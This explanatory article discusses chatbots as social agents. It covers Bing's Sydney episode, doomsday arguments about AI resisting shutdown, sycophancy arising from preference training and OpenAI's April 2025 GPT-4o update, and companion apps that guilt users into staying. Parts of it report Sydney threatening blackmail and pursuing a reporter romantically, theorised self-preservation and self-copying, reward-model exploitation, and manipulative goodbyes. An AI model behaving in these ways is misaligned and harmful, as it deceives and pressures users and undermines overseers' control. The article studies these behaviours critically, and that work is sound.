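# Conversational AI as a social agent: present harms and how they relate to doomsday scenarios

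## What is AI that acts socially, and how does it differ from a doomsday scenario?

Conversational artificial intelligence (AI) is software that exchanges messages with people in everyday language. People use it to find information and to write, and many also use it for advice, friendship or romance. Some newer systems can contact people or publish text without someone approving each step. Social agency is the capacity to respond to social norms and to affect relationships, reputations and institutions with some autonomy. Philosophers disagree about whether it requires a mind.

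Public debate often contrasts the harm such systems do now with a doomsday scenario, in which AI causes human extinction or mass death, usually after escaping human control. The two concerns have different histories and rest on different kinds of evidence, but by late 2026 they apply to many of the same systems.

### Language models, chatbots, companions and agents

A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Developers then train it further to answer questions and carry out requests. A writer for The Conversation, a site where academics address the general public, compared the mechanism to a phone's auto-complete, which predicts the next likely word. At a large enough scale, the same operation produces whole paragraphs, but a probable continuation may or may not be true.

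A chatbot is a language model that a company offers to the public as a conversation partner. In a looser sense, chatbots are much older than language models. Joseph Weizenbaum built ELIZA, a very simple conversational program, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology between 1964 and 1966. Henry Shevlin recounts in *All too human?* that many students found it easy to talk to and even shared quite personal information with it. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and it reached 100 million users within two months.

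Companion chatbots, such as Replika, are those that people design or use mainly for friendship, romance or emotional support. The definition covers use as well as design because people also seek company from software with another official purpose. Shevlin mentions AI tutors, life coaches and therapists, and warns that rules aimed at companion products may miss them.

On its own, a language model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. It works from the text it is given, and it can take in only a limited amount at once. For this reason, Shevlin thought ChatGPT was poorly suited to a lasting relationship. Memory features work around the limit by storing details from earlier conversations and adding them to the text the model receives in later ones, so a divorce a user mentioned in March can come up again in June.

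An AI agent is a language model that can take a series of actions without approval of each step and can use tools, which are connections to other software such as a search engine, a web browser or an email account. Scientific American's *AI Agents with More Autonomy Than Chatbots Are Coming* describes an agent that plans a holiday by booking flights and reserving tables. If the best flight is full, the agent tries another airline. Computer scientists also use the word "agent" more loosely. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, told the magazine that his field has for decades viewed all systems as agents, some of them very simple.

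One model can fill all of these roles, depending on what its developer has connected to it.

### Sydney, February 2023

The chatbot in Microsoft's search engine Bing was the first that a wide public saw apparently pursuing a goal in conversation. Microsoft opened it to a limited group of testers in early February 2023. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's technology and had been code-named Sydney during development, and testers soon found that it would call itself by that name.

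In *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*, New York Times technology columnist Kevin Roose (2023) described a two-hour conversation with the chatbot on the evening of 14 February. He first asked about its name and rules. Then he brought up the psychologist Carl Jung's idea of a shadow self, the part of a person that holds repressed desires, and asked the chatbot to describe its own as frankly as possible. It initially replied that it might not have one. After more prodding, it generated a list of wishes: to be free, to break its rules, and to be alive. A later reply mentioned engineering a deadly virus and obtaining nuclear access codes, and what appeared to be a safety filter immediately deleted that message.

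About an hour into the conversation, the chatbot wrote, unprompted, "I'm Sydney, and I'm in love with you." Roose answered that he was happily married, and the chatbot kept replying that he was not. When he asked for help choosing a garden rake, it gave sensible advice and then returned to the subject of love. The exchange looked like pursuit because the chatbot returned to a subject he had tried to drop. Its talk of a shadow self is much weaker evidence, since Roose had asked for it.

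Other testers met hostility. Marvin von Hagen, a 23-year-old student from Germany, posted the chatbot's confidential rules on Twitter and five days later asked it what it knew about him. According to TIME's *The New AI-Powered Bing Is Threatening Users. That’s No Laughing Matter*, it listed his public details correctly and called him a potential threat to its "integrity and confidentiality". Seth Lazar, a philosophy professor, made a screen recording of a message that included the words "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you, I can hack you" and then vanished. Matt O’Brien, in *Is Bing too belligerent?*, reported that the chatbot compared an Associated Press reporter to Hitler and claimed to have evidence tying the reporter to a murder in the 1990s. In pettier disputes, testers corrected the chatbot when it gave the year as 2022, and it told them to change their attitude (Fortune, 2023).

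Sydney could search the web and write messages, but little else. Roose pointed out that it could write about hacking a computer or spreading propaganda but had no means of doing either. Sending email was still on Microsoft's list of features that users had requested. Sydney also apparently kept no memory of its conversations. When the Associated Press asked it for comment, it replied that it did not recall the exchange. Web search partly made up for this, since it could find von Hagen's post and news stories about the chatbot's mistakes. Sydney could do harm only through what it wrote. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, told O'Brien that Microsoft was disingenuous to treat the failures as a matter of tone when the chatbot sometimes defamed people and could suggest that users harm others.

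Nobody established exactly why it behaved this way. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week of testing, reported that conversations of 15 or more questions could confuse the model and that it tended to reflect the user's tone. Length cannot be the whole explanation, because the Associated Press got defensive replies after a handful of questions about past errors. Roose wondered whether the model was drawing on science fiction in which an AI seduces a human, or whether his own questions had prompted the behavior. Microsoft soon capped conversations at five exchanges per session and 50 per day, and cleared the text after each session. By the company's count, only about 1% of conversations had reached 50 or more messages.

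Von Hagen did not feel in danger because the chatbot could do so little, but he and some AI researchers saw the episode as a sign of worse to come.

### The standard doomsday scenario

Philosophers had described that worse outcome long before. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills. If well-meaning programmers mistakenly gave such a system the sole goal of making as many paperclips as possible, it would resist any attempt to change that goal and would turn first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. The harm would come from the system having a goal that is not ours and enough power to carry it out, rather than from malice.

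The example rests on a more general argument, which starts from the claim that intelligence does not fix goals, so an extremely capable system could have almost any goal (the orthogonality thesis). The instrumental convergence thesis adds that very different goals give reason to take the same intermediate steps, such as staying switched on, keeping the goal unchanged and acquiring resources. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that even a robot whose only purpose is chess would, without special precautions, resist being turned off and try to copy itself onto other machines. Omohundro (2016) later explained more simply, in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, that a machine that is off plays no chess, so a machine whose goal is good chess should try to stay on. If such a system is also more capable than the people who want to stop it, they fail, and humanity loses control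 of its future or dies out.

Bostrom did not think that isolating an AI system would necessarily help, because a system that could reach the world only through a text interface might still persuade its keepers to release it.

Critics dispute the inference that a system would do something because it would be useful. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow observes that being a billionaire might well help him pursue his ends, but he is very unlikely to try to become one because the money is not worth the time it would take. An agent's choices also depend on what it would have to give up and on its chance of failure. A superintelligent machine whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to hoard resources, since that would delay the delivery.

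Gallow formalizes the point by representing a system's desires as a function that assigns a number to each way the world might be, with higher numbers for worlds that better satisfy those desires. He then supposes that the function is chosen at random, and asks which acts a perfectly rational system would choose. He uses a deliberately weak definition of convergence, on which an act is convergent if the system picks it from *n* options with a probability greater than 1/*n*. He finds biases toward acts that leave less to chance, acts that preserve present desires, and acts that allow more choices later. He finds no such general bias toward survival, self-improvement or acquiring resources, and concludes that the argument at best weakly supports a prediction of catastrophe.

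This seriously weakens the claim that catastrophe is the default outcome. It does less to weaken the claim that catastrophe is possible, because people will find it hard to correct a system that tends to preserve its desires. Real systems also do not get their goals at random. Gallow assumes that they do for the sake of argument, but accepts that training for a task may well make a desire to perform that task more likely than any other. That would be reassuring if training reliably produced what developers wanted, but with Sydney it did not. Gallow recommends less speculation and more careful empirical work.

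### The two problems side by side

Researchers usually separate social risks from existential ones by their scope and by whether society can recover, as the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) notes in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The table adds three more points of comparison.

| | AI that acts socially | Doomsday scenario |
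|---|---|---|
| Who suffers the harm | Users, people close to them, and people whom the system contacts or writes about | Everyone, including people who have never used AI |
| How many at once | Usually one person or a small circle, though one model may hold millions of conversations | Most or all of humanity |
| Can people undo it? | Often, at least in part; never after a death | No |
| How capable must the system be? | Fluent text is enough | Able to defeat organised human efforts to stop it |
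| What evidence exists? | Transcripts, experiments, court cases, incident reports | Theoretical arguments, thought experiments and indirect evidence from existing systems |

The distinctions between the columns are not absolute. Even a system that cannot hold a conversation can contribute to large harm. In the 2010s, Facebook's algorithms, which were meant to keep users engaged, promoted hateful content about the Rohingya minority in Myanmar and, according to Scientific American, ultimately helped to fuel an ethnic cleansing campaign that killed thousands. Harms also vary in how reversible they are. A user can recover from a frightening evening with a chatbot, but several families have gone to court over deaths that they blame on one. Kasirzadeh also argues that social harms could accumulate until society fails beyond repair.

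Present harms can be studied directly, since anyone can read the transcript of Roose's conversation and researchers can run experiments on thousands of other conversations. People may still disagree about how common a harm is or what caused it. Human extinction has no past cases to count, and Kasirzadeh cautions that numerical estimates of unprecedented risks rest on scarce or unreliable data. Bostrom argued that stakes this high deserve serious thought even if the probability is small. Weighing the two problems therefore means comparing observed harms of uncertain frequency with a possible disaster of uncertain probability, without a common unit to measure them.

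The comparison is most dated in how it treats capability. In 2003 Bostrom called the ethical issues of superintelligence "quite distinct" from those of existing systems. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, by Bostrom and Yudkowsky, likewise has one section on the near future of AI and another on AI that approaches human intelligence. In this older usage, "near-term" meant "before very capable AI".

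That division no longer separates present problems from future ones, because harm through conversation and the control of very capable systems are now both current problems, often with the same model. In late 2026, the models that people chat with also work as agents, and they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. This does not make them superintelligent by Bostrom's definition, which requires vast superiority in practically every field.

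## Can a chatbot be a social agent without having a mind?

In *Social Agency for Artifacts*, Symons and Abumusab (2024) argue that chatbots act in the social world without consciousness or intentions. Many philosophers would say that an action needs an intention behind it, so Sydney did not act when it appeared to pursue Kevin Roose, because nobody has shown that it wanted anything. Symons and Abumusab also argue that people who look only at the effects on individual users will overlook some of the harm.

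### What counts as an agent

Engineering textbooks use the word "agent" loosely. One, by Alan Mackworth and David Poole, defines an agent as something that acts in an environment, and its examples include worms, thermostats, airplanes and countries. In their textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig expect more of a computer agent, which should operate autonomously, perceive its surroundings, persist over time, adapt to change, and create and pursue goals. Neither definition explains how an action differs from a mere event. When a doctor taps a patient's knee and the leg kicks, most people would not say the patient did anything.

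Philosophers have tried since the 1950s to say what separates agents from other things. On the standard view, which Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson defended, agency depends on intention. Symons and Abumusab call such views threshold accounts, because nothing counts as an agent until it meets a fixed standard. Kenneth Himma sets the standard at consciousness. He argues that an agent must have mental states, such as beliefs and desires, that can directly cause what it does, and that having them seems to presuppose being conscious. Philip Brey holds that actions are intentional and depend on a capacity for rational thought. Carissa Véliz argues that algorithms cannot be moral agents because they are not conscious, and sometimes seems to make consciousness a condition of agency in general. Véliz also points out that tornadoes move without human help, and that this tells us nothing about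 whether they are agents. Engineers therefore cannot show that a system is an agent just by showing that it runs without human control.

Symons and Abumusab reply that a standard taken from adult human psychology leaves out clear cases of agency. A toddler who grabs another child's toy is acting, even if she cannot weigh the consequences. This example counts more against Brey's demand for rational thought than against Anscombe and Davidson, because the toddler does have an intention.

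Their other argument is practical. If a Tesla crashes while its autopilot is steering, an investigator has to know which decisions the software made in order to divide the blame between the driver and the developer. Anti-lock brakes raise the same issue on a smaller scale. They release and reapply faster than a driver can notice, so nobody can hold the driver responsible for each adjustment. A defender of the threshold account could answer that investigators also trace what a faulty valve did, without calling the valve an agent. The cases therefore show that people need a way to describe what such systems do on their own, but not that they have to call it "agency".

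Symons and Abumusab propose instead that agency comes in degrees and in kinds. A self-driving car may have a high degree of agency on an open highway and less in a busy city. It may handle space and speed better than a person yet have almost no social agency. Pedestrians in Lisbon might expect a car to drive partly onto the sidewalk to let an ambulance through a narrow street, while the same maneuver might alarm pedestrians in San Francisco. Local drivers know this, but the autopilot did not seem able to adapt to such differences. A chatbot has the opposite strengths, since it can hold a conversation but cannot steer anything.

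### Three conditions for a minimal agent

Symons and Abumusab turn to research on simple organisms for a lower standard. In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde compared definitions from computer science, robotics and biology and found that they shared the idea of a system doing something by itself, according to certain goals or norms, in a particular environment. They derived three conditions from this idea and argued that an agent must meet all of them.

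The individuality condition requires a system to mark itself off from its surroundings. A bacterium does so by producing and repairing its own membrane. A desk, a lamp and a computer, by contrast, make up a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them.

Interactional asymmetry means that the system is an active source of its interactions with its environment. Symons and Abumusab illustrate this with a cloud and a gliding bird. Air currents carry both, but the cloud's path depends entirely on physical conditions, while the bird makes small movements that change where the wind takes it. The bird uses very little energy to do this, so the asymmetry does not depend on the amount of energy used.

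Barandiaran and colleagues also put the idea in mathematical form. Let *S* be the state of the system and *E* the state of its environment. Each changes over time in a way that depends on both:

d*S*/d*t* = *F*(*S*, *E*)

d*E*/d*t* = *G*(*S*, *E*)

Up to this point the relation is symmetrical, and it would describe a cloud as well as a bird. Both equations hold under certain background conditions, and *p* stands for some of these. An agent can change *p* through its own state, at least for a limited time:

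Δ*p* = *H*(*S*)

A person who dives off a cliff and a person who falls off it move through the air in nearly the same way. The difference is that the diver's muscles changed one of the conditions, contact with solid ground, and gravity then pulled the diver down.

The remaining condition, normativity, requires the system to regulate its activity by its own norms, so that it can succeed or fail. A bacterium seeking food can fail to reach it, unlike a planet moving under gravity, which has nothing to fail at. The table shows how Barandiaran and colleagues sort some test cases.

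| Case | Is it an individual? | Is it the source of the activity? | Does the activity serve its own norms? | Is it an agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Kitten that its mother is warming | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Bacterium swimming toward food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### The conditions applied to Sydney

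Roose's conversation with Sydney makes a good test, because the chatbot seemed so active in it.

Sydney came closest to meeting the condition of interactional asymmetry. It could write only in reply to Roose, but it could change the direction of the exchange within a reply, as it did when it followed its advice about garden rakes with more talk of love. It could do this partly because a language model continues text that includes its own earlier output, so Sydney's first declaration of love was part of the material from which it produced the later ones. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, accept that this loop moves a language model some way toward being the source of its own activity, and that adding memory, planning and tools moves it further. They still regard the condition as only partly met, because a chatbot does nothing until it is prompted. An AI agent that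 works for hours after a single instruction meets the condition better than Sydney did.

Whether a chatbot meets the normativity condition depends on whose norms count. Symons and Abumusab point to the rules that developers build in, such as the 23 conversation rules in DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow. Sydney also had built-in rules, and it followed ordinary conversational conventions, such as answering a question about rakes with advice about rakes. Barandiaran and colleagues want the norms to be the system's own. Such norms can still come from other people, as most human manners do, but a person who adopts a social norm has something at stake in it, because breaking it can affect who they are to others. Similarly, a bacterium that swims the wrong way may starve. Nothing comparable happened to Sydney when the conversation went badly. Microsoft limited the length of conversations, but it did so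 to meet its own standards.

Individuality is the condition for agency that chatbots meet least well. Symons and Abumusab argue that a conversation needs distinguishable parties, so anyone who accepts that people converse with chatbots must accept that a chatbot is, in some minimal sense, an individual. This establishes that an observer can tell the two sides of a transcript apart. Barandiaran and colleagues require the system to draw the boundary itself, because otherwise its identity depends on an observer, whose own identity would then need explaining. In Sydney's case, it is hard to say where even an observer should draw the boundary. The same model was serving other testers, its name came from its developers, and the character that declared its love apparently left no trace in the system after the session. Barandiaran and Almendros find the same difficulty in ChatGPT, where the individual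 could be the text that the model is processing, the fixed operations that transform it, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it processes.

They conclude that ChatGPT is not an autonomous agent because it does not meet the conditions of individuality and normativity. Their conclusion is somewhat more credible because Barandiaran helped write the conditions. They propose calling ChatGPT an "interlocutor automaton", a kind of library that talks. Its output is structured like purposeful speech because it learned from texts that people wrote for a purpose, but it has no purpose of its own.

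Symons and Abumusab set looser conditions for agency and so reach a more favorable conclusion about chatbots. They require an identifiable system that adjusts its dealings with its environment according to rules, but they don't require it to sustain itself. A thermostat arguably meets these conditions too. This doesn't defeat their account, since they think agency comes in degrees, but it means their argument depends mostly on what they mean by "social".

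One of the two, AbuMusab, has since proposed in *LLMs belong in our social ontology as social agents* that the ability to hold a conversation is enough to make a chatbot social. The chatbot must give coherent and relevant replies, keep doing so for a reasonable time when the conversation takes an unforeseen turn, and succeed in perhaps 70% of cases or more. A customer-service menu that accepts typed commands does not qualify. Conversation also involves picking up what people imply. If John asks Jane whether she is coming to a party and she says that she has to babysit, she means no. AbuMusab cites 2023 research in which GPT-4 recognized such implications 84% of the time, close to the human range of 86% to 92%. AbuMusab takes no position on whether such models have beliefs, because the proposal requires only that they can converse in this way.

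### Agency and moral responsibility

Calling a chatbot an agent does not make it a proper target of blame. An industrial robot arm might count as a minimal agent, as AbuMusab notes, but it takes no part in social life. Infants and many animals act and take part in social life, yet people do not normally hold them morally responsible. Philosophers disagree about how strict the further conditions for moral agency are. One plausible condition is the ability to reflect on reasons for acting. A chatbot can produce reasons when asked, but Symons and AbuMusab doubt that it has the internal structure to reflect on them as an adult might.

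Their Tesla example relies on this distinction. An investigator who finds that the software braked too late has described what the car did. The investigator can then ask, without blaming the car, whether the driver should have been watching the road or the developer should have tested the software better. Which people or companies should answer for an AI agent's acts is a further question, and partly a legal one.

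### Harm that consent and privacy do not cover

Symons and Abumusab care about social agency mainly because of social harm, which they define as damage to relationships, norms or institutions that does not always reduce to harm to particular people or groups. One of their examples is CarynAI, a chatbot that the Snapchat influencer Caryn Marjorie marketed as a "virtual girlfriend". It was trained on video and audio recordings of her, and customers paid $1 a minute for romantic conversation. In May 2023 it had about 1,000 customers, and Marjorie expected that around 20,000 of her 1.8 million followers would eventually subscribe.

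A typical ethical review would ask whether Marjorie controls the use of her likeness, whether customers understand that they are talking to software, and whether the service keeps their messages private. Even if all the answers are satisfactory, there is still the question of what happens to dating and marriage if services like this become common. Symons and Abumusab develop the point most fully in discussing sex robots. A human lover has interests and desires that a partner ought to respect, and people often adjust their own wishes in response. A machine requires no such adjustment. People who get used to that may put less effort into human relationships, or expect more convenience than most human partners could provide. Some of the harm would then fall on people who had never used the service or consented to anything. Privacy rules would not protect them, because nobody would have exposed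 their data.

The other, more mundane example is Duet, an AI system that Google was about to add to its videoconference service, Google Meet, in 2023. Duet would attend a meeting in a user's place, deliver the user's main points, take notes, and give latecomers a private summary. Suppose eight colleagues who meet weekly have all agreed to this, and their company stores the records securely. One of them sends Duet and saves an hour. The others now spend part of the meeting talking to software, so they have less reason to come. Before long they send proxies too, and the meeting has effectively ended, although everyone consented at every step and no one decided to end it.

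Both examples are forecasts. A thousand customers are too few to change courtship in a whole country, and Symons and Abumusab have no data on how those customers behaved afterward. Researchers have since run trials of models that seek a relationship with their users. Disruption is also not necessarily a loss. Symons and Abumusab admit that few people would miss the old-fashioned business meeting, and they leave others to work out what is valuable in the relationships that AI might displace.

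An individualist can object that a weakened institution matters only because some people end up worse off. Symons and Abumusab largely set this debate aside. But a weaker version of their claim holds even if all harm is ultimately harm to individuals. Checking whether each user got a fair deal will not reveal harm to non-users or harm that appears only when many people make the same choice.

Social harm does not require an agent either. Television changed family life, and people could study its effects without a theory of its agency. CarynAI and Duet differ from television because each takes a place that a person used to occupy, as a romantic partner or as a colleague. They can do this because they respond to what people say, a capacity that Symons and Abumusab call social agency.

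### Is agency only something that people attribute?

In *Agents without Agency*, a 2025 conference paper, Timaite and Castelle criticize Symons and Abumusab's approach because it still treats agency as a property of a single system, even though it no longer requires intentions. Drawing on sociology and anthropology, they argue that agency arises between parties, when people hold something to account by praising or blaming it, recognizing its right to act, or expecting it to meet obligations. The same chatbot can therefore be an agent to one person and not to another. Only one of the six definitions of an agent they examined from mid-1990s AI research gave accountability any role.

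On this view it is meaningless to say that AI systems have "increasing agency", because there is no quantity to increase. Timaite and Castelle add that such talk benefits companies, because a company that convinces the public its product is an agent can blame the product when something goes wrong. They warn that this "agency washing" could let companies escape liability, especially if the law were to treat AI systems as persons.

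The objection works against any single scale of agency, so the best reply is to drop the scale and compare systems on separate capacities. The working paper *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) describes agency as a profile of seven capacities: representing the environment, pursuing goals, forming expectations about the results of different behaviors, choosing between those behaviors, planning, learning from feedback, and doing all of this without outside control. A robot vacuum that maps a room and switches itself on when dust builds up has several of these to a low degree, while a particle of dust that a draft blows along the same path has none. It may be impossible to rank two systems overall, so the phrase "more agency" can indeed be empty. But one system can still plan further ahead than another or need fewer approvals, and people can check this without first asking whom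 anyone would blame.

Symons and Abumusab separate agency from moral responsibility, so a company cannot conclude that its product is at fault just because the product is an agent. That makes the excuse invalid, but it will not stop companies from trying it. Timaite and Castelle are right that the word "agent" is easily used this way, which is a good reason to name the developer whenever describing what an AI agent did.

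Timaite and Castelle's own account also has a problem. If a chatbot is an agent whenever someone treats it as one, it is hard to explain how a person who treats it as a devoted partner could be mistaken. Symons and Abumusab insist that users' opinions cannot settle whether a chatbot is an agent. Barandiaran and Almendros, who deny that chatbots are agents, also refuse to leave the question to social convention. Timaite and Castelle want regulators to decide which systems to license as agents, so they could reply that individual users do not have the only say.

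### Roles that a chatbot cannot fill

Ferrario, Termine and Facchini, in *Social Misattributions in Conversations with Large Language Models*, presented at the same conference, examine how such mistakes happen. A social misattribution occurs when a conversation leads someone to assign another party a role that requires abilities it lacks. This can happen between people, as in their example of Mr. X, a popular entomology teacher who plays the clarinet and has to teach a course on the history of music. He reads a few books over the summer and speaks with vague confidence, and his students come to see him as an expert.

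With chatbots, the error can grow out of small judgments. A user who thinks a chatbot "understood" that ants and termites are not closely related may come to think that it understands insects as an entomologist does, and then trust its advice about a hornet nest on the porch. Similarly, after a few good exchanges with a chatbot designed for psychiatric support, someone may come to believe that it has a deep emotional understanding of them and defer to it as they would to a psychiatrist. Other researchers have suggested that people can avoid these errors by thinking of a chatbot as an actor playing a character. Ferrario and colleagues disagree because they think the convincing performance itself misleads people.

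Ferrario and colleagues count the attribution of a role as mistaken only if the system lacks the abilities that the role requires, and they accept that a chatbot really can be a concise assistant. They do not discuss Symons and Abumusab, but calling a chatbot a "social agent" could easily look like another mistaken attribution. The best answer is that the role requires little. By the same standard, a conversation partner has to be able to converse, while a psychiatrist needs empathy and expertise, neither of which Symons and Abumusab attribute to chatbots. The role is still one-sided, since the user assigns the chatbot a social identity and the chatbot does not assign one in return.

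Symons and Abumusab share the broader worry that any talk of agency encourages people to see minds where there are none. They point out that many chatbots call themselves "I" and refer to histories and bodies they do not have, and that developers use these features to gain users' trust. They also expect common sense to become less reliable as chatbots' obvious failures disappear.

Avoiding the word "agent" would probably not help much, because people respond socially to chatbots even when they know they are talking to software. One user told a therapy chatbot, "I know you are not real", and then shared family pictures from Disneyland and thanked it. Barandiaran and Almendros warn that people who dismiss language models as mere statistical processors often conclude that the main danger is other people taking them seriously, and so neglect what the systems can do. The harm that Symons and Abumusab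 fear from CarynAI could occur even if every customer knew that it had no feelings.

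## Why do chatbots flatter, befriend and hold on to their users?

Sycophancy is the tendency of a model to agree with, flatter or validate its user more than the facts warrant. In experiments published in Science in March 2026, 11 models endorsed users' positions 49% more often than people did, according to Business Standard. Many chatbots also express warmth and feelings of their own and show personal interest in the user, which is called relationship-seeking behavior. Some companion chatbots object when the user tries to leave. These behaviors can come from training on people's approval, from a company's product decisions, or from what users write and store.

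### Training on approval

Developers turn a language model into a chatbot by training it further, first on examples of good answers. They then use preference training, which adjusts the model to produce answers that people rate more highly.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual procedure. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. After collecting many such choices, developers train a second program, the reward model, to predict them. It assigns each answer a number, the reward *r*. The chance that a person prefers answer *a* to answer *b* then depends only on the gap between their rewards:

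P(*a* preferred to *b*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*))))

Here exp(*x*) is the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*. Equal rewards give a chance of 50%, and the chance approaches 100% as the gap grows.

Developers then train the chatbot to write answers with a high reward, but they subtract a penalty for moving away from its starting point. Without the penalty, the chatbot could drift toward unusual answers that the reward model scores badly wrong, or keep giving the same few high-scoring answers. A number called beta (β) sets the strength of the penalty. If training reaches its mathematical optimum, the result is:

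new probability of an answer = original probability × exp(*r*/β) / *Z*

*Z* is the number that makes the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1. A smaller β lets the reward shift those probabilities further from their starting values.

Suppose a user asks whether a business plan is any good, and the model can give either a flattering answer or a candid one. If raters prefer the flattering answer 60% of the time, the odds are 1.5, and the reward gap is the natural logarithm of 1.5, about 0.405. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of flattery by exp(0.405/0.1), or about 58. If the two answers were equally likely at first, the trained model flatters about 98% of the time, even though 40% of raters preferred candor. With β at 1, it would flatter 60% of the time, matching the raters.

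The example is only an illustration, and its result depends on the starting point. A model that flattered 1% of the time before training would do so about 37% of the time afterward. Real models choose among a vast number of possible answers, and training usually stops short of the optimum. Reward models learn from a limited number of comparisons and make mistakes, which a chatbot can learn to exploit. Companies also combine several rewards, including some for accuracy and safety, and these can offset any reward for flattery. Rafailov and colleagues' method skips the separate reward model and trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons, but it has the same optimum, so it does not remove the problem.

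Preference training can increase or reduce sycophancy. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show mathematically that it increases sycophancy when the agreeing answers a model would already give earn more reward on average than the correcting ones. Training can reduce sycophancy even if raters prefer agreement in most comparisons, because a few comparisons in which they overwhelmingly reject it can give the correcting answers the higher average reward.

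To measure how often the reward favors agreement, the researchers used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes a right one. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. When the researchers then drew several answers from a chatbot and kept the one with the highest reward, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others. Companies' private reward models may differ.

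Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the question rates the answers, because that person shares the misconception. They did not test this, but a chatbot's thumbs-up button collects ratings this way.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI used such ratings in an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. It released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, stoked their anger and encouraged rash decisions. By Sunday, 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before the user's first message. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

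OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Its longer account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company did not say how much each change had contributed, so the episode is weaker evidence about thumbs-up ratings than it first appears.

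It is stronger evidence that testing can miss sycophancy. OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test that could block a release, and it released the update. Trials that measure user approval are badly suited to detecting sycophancy, because sycophancy improves the score.

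### Warmth as a design choice

A chatbot can also become sycophantic without anyone rating its answers. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Nature, April 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and told GPT-4o to make them warmer without changing the meaning or the facts. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o itself and two versions of Meta's Llama, to imitate the rewritten replies.

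The researchers tested each model before and after this training on trivia, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medical questions. The original models got 4% to 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by an average of 7.43 percentage points, with the largest increase, 8.6 points, on the medical questions. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than the average for any of the tasks. The gap in error rates between the warm and original models was 11 points when users stated a false belief and 11.9 points when they said they were sad. It shrank to 5.24 points when users expressed admiration for the model.

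Training of any kind can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, concise style. Those models did about as well as the originals, and sometimes better. The warm models scored nearly as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, and refused harmful requests as often. The most likely explanation is that people often soften the truth when they write warmly, and the models learned both habits, though the researchers leave the cause open.

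The models in the study are old by late 2026, and a company might be able to make a chatbot both warm and accurate with more elaborate training. But many smaller companies build companion chatbots with the simple method Ibrahim and colleagues used.

### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

Companies that sell companionship have a financial reason to prolong conversations, since they earn money from subscriptions, advertising and in-app purchases. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined what six apps did when a user tried to leave. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then said goodbye.

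Two of the researchers independently judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative, for example by making the user feel guilty for leaving or hinting at something worth staying for. PolyBuzz had the highest share of manipulative replies, at 59%, followed by Talkie at 57%, Replika at 31%, Character.ai at 26.5% and Chai at 13.5%. The average for these five was 37.4%. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on mental wellness and belongs to a public benefit corporation, produced none.

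This does not prove that anyone at the five companies designed the messages. In some replies the companion grabbed the user's arm, which reads like romantic fiction, and a model could have picked that up from its training text or from the description of its character. A company could also get such messages by testing several versions of its chatbot and keeping the one that held users longest, without anyone writing or even noticing them. Still, Flourish's companion lets users leave without pressing them to stay, so the other companies could presumably make theirs do the same.

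De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether the messages work. They had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then send a farewell. People who received a friendly goodbye sent 0.23 more messages on average and stayed for another 16 seconds. Those who read that Jessie wanted to say one more thing before they went sent 3.6 more messages and stayed for another 98 seconds. Four other tactics, including guilt and pleading, had smaller effects, but all kept people longer than the friendly goodbye did.

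Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" message, and anger explained some of the extra messages in every group, as when people wrote back to complain. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. In a sample of those who kept writing, 75% said again that they were leaving, and 43% were polite about it. Because the participants were paid and said goodbye on cue, the figures may not apply to someone who has used an app for months. The companies also risk losing users, because in a later experiment the tactics made people more likely to say that they would stop using the app.

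### What users contribute

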